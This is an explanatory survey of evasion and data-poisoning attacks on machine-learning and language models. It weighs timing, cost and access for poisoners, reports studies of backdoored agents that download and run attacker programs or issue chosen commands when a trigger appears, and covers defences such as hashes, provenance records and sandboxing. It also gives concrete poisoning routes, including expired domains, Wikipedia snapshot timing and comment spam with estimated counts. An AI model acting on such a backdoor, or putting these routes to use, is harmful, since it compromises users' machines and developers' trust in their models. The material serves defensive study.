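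The customer doesn't have to assume anything about the supplier, and can check the model's average accuracy with only a few labelled examples. The proof also holds for signature backdoors. This method runs the model on inputs from the whole range, whereas randomised smoothing runs it on inputs close to x*, where the attacker may have corrupted every answer. But the customer must know that the correct answers roughly follow a linear function or one of the other simple forms, and the proofs for these cases also require uniformly distributed inputs. Nobody has shown that recognising road signs or answering questions has such a structure. Goldwasser and colleagues call the results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

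### Robust learning can be harder than ordinary learning

Defending against evasion also has theoretical limits, even when the developer is honest and the data is clean. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an ordinary one, whatever the training method or model type.

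A variant of Tsipras and colleagues' example shows how this can happen. It drops the strong feature and makes each of the 10,000 weak ones equal to 0.1 times the label plus random noise, with the noise independent across features. A learner multiplies each example's features by its label, averages the results and uses the averages as weights. With only four examples, the weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out on new inputs and the classifier is right about 97% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.05 can exploit the noise in all 10,000 weights, and accuracy falls to about 2%. With 100 examples, the weights are much less noisy, and the classifier is right more than 99% of the time even under attack.

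More data may not be enough, because finding a robust classifier can take an infeasible amount of computing. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues first constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm of a certain broad type can find one. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), extended the result to all efficient algorithms, under a standard cryptographic assumption. In the new task, the robust classifier can withstand changes about as large as the inputs.

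These tasks are artificial, and image classifiers have become more robust with more data and computation, so the results don't show that recognising photographs is such a task. Computationally hard problems can also help the defender. According to Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper, Garg and colleagues had earlier used digital signatures to build classifiers that have adversarial examples an attacker can't feasibly find.

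### Does theory support the asymmetry?

The certificates don't show whether evasion is easier to defend against than poisoning, because a distance between images and a number of poisoned items have no common scale. Smoothing looks more practical, since it worked with a large network on ImageNet, while the vote over shards tolerated nine poisoned images on CIFAR-10. But both methods lose a good deal of accuracy in exchange for guarantees against small attacks.

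The difference between evasion and poisoning is clearer in the hardness results, and it comes from secrecy. A defender with the weights can run any efficient search that an evasion attacker can, though Bubeck and colleagues show that training on the examples it finds may still fail. A supplier who plants a signature backdoor holds a secret key, and without it the defender provably can't generate a single trigger unless they break the signature scheme.

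That result applies to people who train or edit the model. Under Kaneko's theorem, someone who can only add mislabelled examples to a dataset does not have the same advantage. The theoretical distinction between dishonest suppliers and other attackers is therefore sharper than the one between poisoning and evasion. Against an ordinary data poisoner, the defender's main obstacle is finding inputs that contain the trigger, and none of these theorems establishes how hard that is.

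## Who moves last, and what poisoning costs the attacker

Unlike an evasion attacker, someone who can only poison data has to act before the defender does. The best argument that poisoning is the easier problem starts from this difference in timing.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, make the point in their ethics statement, where they justify publishing results that might encourage attackers. The attacker chooses the poisoned samples first, they write, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. They therefore expect publicity to help defenders more. They don't develop the argument further, but a full version would need five premises:

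1. An evasion attacker acts after the developer has fixed the defence, and can keep trying until something works.
2. A poisoner commits first, so the defender can examine the poison with methods the attacker has never seen.
3. The poisoner needs access to the training data, and has to get enough poison into it.
4. The effect of the poison has to survive the rest of training.
5. A backdoor's trigger has to reach the deployed model.

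An evasion attacker needs only one input that works, while a poisoner has to succeed at each of these steps. The premise about evasion is well supported, since adaptive attackers broke most of the published text defences they targeted. A company that hosts its own model can at least watch for attacks and update the defence, which a developer who has released the weights can't do. The premises about poisoning need more checking.

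### How much poison a language model needs

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would need 260 million tokens of poison for a model trained on 260 billion tokens, which would make large models hard to attack. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in separate runs, scattering the documents at random through the data, and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

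The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when each token of a text is hard to predict from the ones before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens))

Here T is the number of tokens. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

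The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The extra text didn't dilute the poison, possibly because larger models learn from fewer examples.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and mixed the poison with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. They fitted the attack success rate with the formula

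success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit equally well, but the raw results also show little effect of dataset size. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000.

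So a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to put the poison, and doesn't protect the model by diluting it. But the figure of 250 documents comes from testing one simple behaviour in models much smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour takes more poison.

### Getting poison into the data

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker can already change the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would do it. Large image datasets often consist of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. When one of the domain names expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a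 year.

The buyer can't change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether controlling the images was enough. They replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

An attacker could also poison Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, and Wikipedia captured articles for these snapshots in a predictable order. A malicious edit made just before an article was captured would stay in the snapshot permanently. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which is far more than 250 documents contain.

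Most training text comes from the wider web, where developers discard much of what they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of 181,857 pages. When they replaced real comments with poison in saved copies of such pages, 71.9% of the poison survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of that survived filtering. The overall probability for a random page is

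0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those have no comments, so the attacker would only need to post about 6,300 times. A bot could easily do that, although many sites may block it. Graf and colleagues ran no live tests, for ethical reasons.

The two results are harder to combine than this suggests, because Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, much of it gibberish, while the comments averaged fewer than 40 words. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in normal prose. Adverts didn't work, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

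Access is therefore a real obstacle for attackers, but not a prohibitive one. It is less clear whether any attacker has overcome it. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs of their domain attack and found no malicious case. The closest match was a domain whose new owner was serving adverts. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems more generally, warns that the lack of known cases may reflect survivorship bias, because victims are reluctant to report attacks and attackers have no reason to.

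### Surviving the rest of training

After learning from web text, a language model goes through several more stages of training, which could weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text, its language-switching backdoor slowly became less reliable. In the Llama experiments, poison placed at the start of fine-tuning lost nearly all its effect after enough clean examples.

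Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training on a small scale by teaching models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for the 6.9-billion-parameter model the rate fell almost to zero. But these examples directly opposed the behaviour the attacker had planted, so the defender in effect knew what to train against. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and so did not demonstrate a complete attack.

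Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. The table shows the share of prompts on which it did so at least once in 32 attempts.

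| Parameters | Trigger: a company's name in a file path | Trigger: a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean post-training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, and the larger models were easier to attack. But the attack took about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500, ten times the number in Souly and colleagues' headline result, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single run of the largest model. Hu and colleagues didn't test smaller amounts of poison with the file-path trigger, which was about nine times as effective as the rare string at 0.1% poison.

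At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try roughly 370 million pages to get 500,000 documents into the training set. So the most alarming figures, 250 documents and 92.7%, come from different attacks, and nobody has shown a low-effort attack that works reliably after full post-training. However, even a 1.4% success rate might satisfy an attacker who can reach many users.

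Some poisoning effects are weaker in larger models after instruction tuning. Graf and colleagues trained models on text without a trigger that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before instruction tuning, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Afterwards, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept more of the effect. Graf and colleagues used only 40 poisoned examples for each pair of companies, while Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style of theirs widely. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

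### Getting the trigger to the model

A backdoor attacker doesn't always have to add the trigger to the input, because the victim's own request may already contain it. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing the name "anthropic" as triggers, and such paths could easily appear on the computers of people who work at or with that company. The backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts with paths that weren't in the poisoned documents, compared with 92.2% for paths that were.

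Ordinary use or testing may set off a natural trigger before the attacker wants it to. A rare string avoids this, but the attacker then has to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page, which is about as hard as delivering a prompt injection. Targeted poisoning and the company preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiment need no trigger, so neither problem applies to them.

### Does the poisoner really commit first?

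A poisoner who posts a document in 2023 can't revise the copy in a developer's archive to evade a filter written in 2026. This favours the defender, and filtering training data has another advantage. If a scanner wrongly flags a model, its developer may lose the whole model, but a developer with hundreds of millions of documents can afford to discard 1% of the clean ones. An imperfect filter also makes the attack more expensive. If it removes a share r of the poison, an attacker who needs m documents to survive must place

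m / (1 − r)

of them. With 250 needed, a filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because so little poison is enough. That seems too pessimistic when each extra document costs the attacker effort, though it is fair when posting is nearly free.

The calculation assumes that the filter can recognise poison. In Graf and colleagues' test, 7.2% of pages with natural comments survived filtering, compared with 5.5% of pages with poison, so the filters hardly distinguished between them. They screened for poor-quality text, and the poison was well written. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was also ordinary prose. Inspecting the trained model is no easier, because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models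 at scale* (2026) points out.

An attacker can also prepare for tools that already exist. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who runs publicly available filters on the poison before posting it, and they note that developers who publish their data and methods help attackers. Against a published filter, a poisoner can keep changing the poison until it gets through, just as an evasion attacker can. Adaptive poison has already defeated several image filters this way. The defender moves last only when using a method the attacker didn't anticipate.

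In the attack on expired domains, the poisoner acts after the inspection. The people who compile the dataset see the original images, and the attacker replaces them before users download them. Hu and colleagues' attacker keeps some control even after deployment, because the model has learnt only a web address and the attacker can change the program at that address at any time.

Recent evidence suggests that a late inspection can work. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that an attacker could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, and that frontier AI agents can find such edits because the weights look anomalous. This attack needs no poisoned data, so checking a dataset wouldn't reveal it. An attacker who knew the weights would be inspected would presumably try to spread the change over more of the network.

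### Users who receive only the weights

The argument about timing also assumes that the defender can inspect the training data, but people who download a finished model usually don't have it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's account of supply-chain attacks on coding agents, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker run code on a user's machine.

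Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, built such checkpoints from two Qwen models and tested them in controlled environments. When the trigger appeared in something the agent read, such as a file, the agent issued a command the attacker had chosen up to 96.2% of the time in the main tests. Syros and colleagues point out that no established procedure can certify that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

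The attack was complicated to build. An earlier method, adapted to the same models, worked at most 1% of the time on unfamiliar code. The new one needed more elaborate fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning to restore the coding ability that the poisoning had damaged. After this repair, the smaller model scored 35.6% on one coding benchmark, above the clean original's 31.0%, which would give users a reason to choose the poisoned version. The larger model still scored below its clean original on both benchmarks.

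Once the model is public, the attacker also can't choose who downloads it or which software runs it. Syros and colleagues planted the backdoor using records from one coding program, Claude Code, where it worked 97.0% of the time for the smaller model and 91.0% for the larger one. In Codex, which issues commands in a different format, the rates fell to 37.3% and 63.0%. Committing first is therefore a disadvantage for the attacker, but the user gains little from moving last.

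The reinforcement learning barely changed the backdoor's success rate, and Syros and colleagues conclude that further training on benign behaviour is not an effective defence. Their evidence is weak, because the reinforcement learning lasted at most 22 steps and the attacker designed it to make the model useful again, not to remove a backdoor.

### What records and controlled pipelines can do

Adversarial training and most repair methods work only if the defender can produce something close enough to the attacker's trigger or its effect. Provenance records, which show where each item came from and who could have changed it, don't require this. A developer can often list the people who could write to a source, even though listing every possible trigger is impossible.

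Cryptographic hashes can restore the defender's advantage in timing. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes when the file does. If the people who compile a dataset publish a hash of every image, a user's software can reject images that have changed since then, so buying an expired domain no longer helps the attacker. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommend taking articles in a random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to undo malicious ones.

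These measures are technically simple, but adoption has been patchy. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted their recommended integrity checks. Three newer datasets came out without hashes even after the attack was published, and most download tools for two older datasets ignored the hashes. Strict checks also discard images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Carlini and colleagues found that about 183 million images in LAION-400M, or 45%, had changed within a year. An exact check would reject all of these images, although there was no sign that any of the changes were malicious.

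For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive copies of a page to find new comments. Removing all comments would block this route whatever the poison looked like, but it would also discard a lot of genuine conversation. Website operators could help by requiring users to log in or limiting how fast they can post. Because a few platforms run most comment sections, a change to one of them could protect many sites. Developers could measure the benefit of such changes by re-estimating the inclusion rate, which is a more direct test than guessing an attacker's trigger.

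Trusted data is most practical where a developer needs relatively little of it. Nobody can check hundreds of billions of tokens by hand, but a developer can control who writes its fine-tuning examples. A few dozen poisoned examples may be enough for an attack at that stage. Contractors often supply this data, and Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate them. If the developer recorded who wrote each example, it could later remove the work of anyone it came to suspect and retrain the model.

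A controlled pipeline extends the same idea to training code and weights by limiting who can change them and recording each change. A developer can also publish a hash of the finished weights, so users can tell if someone has tampered with their copy. This would reveal an intermediary's edits to a few neurons, but not a backdoor that the developer planted before calculating the hash.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent can do, since no developer can guarantee clean data. A backdoored agent still has to issue commands to act, so the surrounding software can run them in an isolated environment, restrict the agent's permissions or ask a person to approve risky actions. None of this requires knowing the trigger. These controls work less well when the harmful output looks like the work the user asked for, such as code with a subtle security flaw.
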